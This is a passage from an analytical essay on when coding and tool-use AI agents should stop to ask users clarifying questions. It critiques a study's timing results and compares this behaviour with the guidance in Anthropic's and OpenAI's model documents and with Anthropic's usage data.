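| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, coding | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, coding | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
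| Constraint, coding | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. They also conclude that an agent that receives information of any kind after the midpoint does worse than if it had never asked.

The first two conclusions describe the tool-use tasks, and the second is overstated even there. Information about inputs raised success by 13 percentage points when it came 10% of the way through, but by only three points at 30%. The third conclusion has little support. The clearest case is tool use with a missing input, where agents succeeded 25% of the time when they were given the information 90% of the way through and 33% when they never got it. Those rates are based on 28 combinations of task and model, so the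 gap amounts to about two of them.

On the coding tasks, late information clearly beat none. Even at 90%, it raised success by 25 percentage points for goals and 12 each for inputs and constraints. But some coding runs normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they were. The coding figures are also noisy. The input row shows agents doing better when told at 10% than when they knew everything from the start, which can't be a real effect. The office tasks are weak evidence because even fully informed agents succeeded on at most 29% of them.

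Gulati and colleagues assume in their model that an agent can't undo the actions it has already taken. If a question could save 18 minutes at the start, it can save at most 7.2 minutes once the agent has finished 60% of the work that depends on the answer, so a 10-minute pause would take more time than it saves. Coding agents may recover more of the saving because they can rewrite code, but the delay still causes extra work. On the coding tasks, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%.

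The researchers also ran 300 office-task sessions in which agents could ask questions and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Most of the models' questions about goals would have come too late to help much on the tool-use tasks, though these models are now old.

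### Specification, questions and review

The study also allows a rough comparison between writing everything down in advance and answering questions along the way. On coding tasks, an answer given 10% of the way through was at least as good as a complete request at the start. A user therefore gains little by specifying in advance what the agent would have asked about in the first few minutes.

A written specification protects the user from an agent that never asks, but the user has to think of each requirement unprompted. To avoid the problem this way, Leth would have needed to mention a second device before anybody had asked where to store the categories. Gulati and colleagues recommend supplying constraints in advance, which makes sense for rules the user already knows, such as a company's security policy.

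An agent can also ask too early. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer gaps when it had to ask without exploring first. The best time to ask about the goal is probably after the agent has read the project but before it has built much. Questions about inputs can wait a little longer, since the agent may find the right file or table by itself.

The study has no condition that matches a review of finished work. The closest is the message at 90%, when the agent has already done most of the work that a wrong guess affects. A reviewer's objection comes later and requires even more rework, so under the rule for asking, an earlier question would have been better in most of these cases. But a reviewer can catch mistakes that neither the specification nor the agent's questions covered, so those two methods reduce the need for review without replacing it.

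### What developers tell their models

The companies that train coding models also publish documents on how those models should behave. Anthropic describes its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), as a statement of its intentions for the model's values and behaviour that plays a crucial role in training. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous.

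The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) addresses the risk that a model misunderstands its task, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. Under the spec, the model should consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

Taken literally, the two statements call for questions in different situations. Anthropic's depends on whether the task is ambiguous, which corresponds to *a*, the agent's chance of guessing wrong. OpenAI's depends on whether an assumption would affect an action, which is closer to *a* and *R* together. An unclear request about a variable's name would meet the first condition but hardly the second. Neither statement covers the chance that the human is wrong, and "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when a pause is too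 much of a burden to be worthwhile.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", describes how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

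For a coding agent, this favours looking for the answer before asking. An agent that remembers that a user's last three apps all synced between devices is less likely to guess wrong about the fourth, and may not need to ask. But if the fourth app is a one-off for a single tablet, the agent may guess wrong with more confidence.

The new version also includes human agency among its five values. Newsroom America reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value could justify asking a question even when the model could guess the answer. Besides avoiding rework, a user who sees the options learns something about their own program.

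Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Deciding whether to interrupt someone is often a difficult case.

A product's settings may matter as much as these documents, since Claude Code's auto mode discourages the questions that Anthropic trains Claude to ask.

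### Whether better models still need to pause

People disagree about how long pauses will matter. Some think pauses compensate for weak models, and that agents will need fewer as they improve.

Anthropic's records of its own staff using Claude Code support this view. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them.

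The two trends are consistent with the model making fewer mistakes, but other changes could have contributed. The staff were also gaining experience with the tool, and they may have grouped their instructions or learned to write better requests. Claude itself judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded. Interventions were averaged over sessions, while the doubling applies only to the hardest tasks, so the two figures don't cover the same work. The average also combines corrections that a better model would have made unnecessary with decisions that the person wanted to make.

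Anthropic's data on users in general show that trust matters as well as ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people were also becoming more willing to let the agent work alone and were giving it more ambitious tasks.

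Pauses may not disappear as models improve, because users may give agents more ambitious tasks. Suppose a better model halves the agent's chance of error in the earlier example, from 30% to 15%. With 90 minutes of rework at stake, asking now saves only 4.5 minutes, so the agent should proceed without asking. But if the user hands over a much larger job, with ten hours of rework at stake, asking saves 30 minutes and is worthwhile again. Better agents also make rework faster, which reduces the time saved by asking.

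Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that human involvement is not "a temporary workaround for immature models". They expect that even if AI writes nearly all code, people will shift their effort to specifying what they want and evaluating the result. More complex tasks involve more decisions, many of them personal, specific to one organisation, or dependent on information that only one person has. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that no model, however capable, can resolve an ambiguous request without outside information.

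This is a strong argument against removing questions altogether, but agents may need fewer of them over time. An agent can get outside information by reading decision records, old conversations or the project's history. When only the user knows something, the agent needs to ask only once if it saves the answer.

Sometimes the agent can't find out what the user wants because the user has not yet formed a preference. Wang and colleagues suggest this when they write that real programming involves evolving goals and that users change their minds mid-task. In their example, an agent building a portfolio website asks whether to use Tailwind, a popular styling toolkit, or plain CSS, the standard language for styling web pages. The user replies, "CSS, also make it reusable." The question prompted a requirement that wasn't in the request and that the user may not have had in mind before.

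The rule for asking doesn't handle such cases well. It compares the agent's guess with the right answer, but here the user works out the right answer partly by considering the question. A very capable model might still predict the user's conclusion. If it built the program from that prediction, the program would suit the user, but the user would not have done the reasoning and might be less able to explain later why the program works as it does.

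Wang and colleagues offer an argument but don't measure how common these decisions are. Changed requirements accounted for only 5% of interruptions in Anthropic's study, but that figure excludes people who changed their minds while answering the agent's question or after seeing the finished work.
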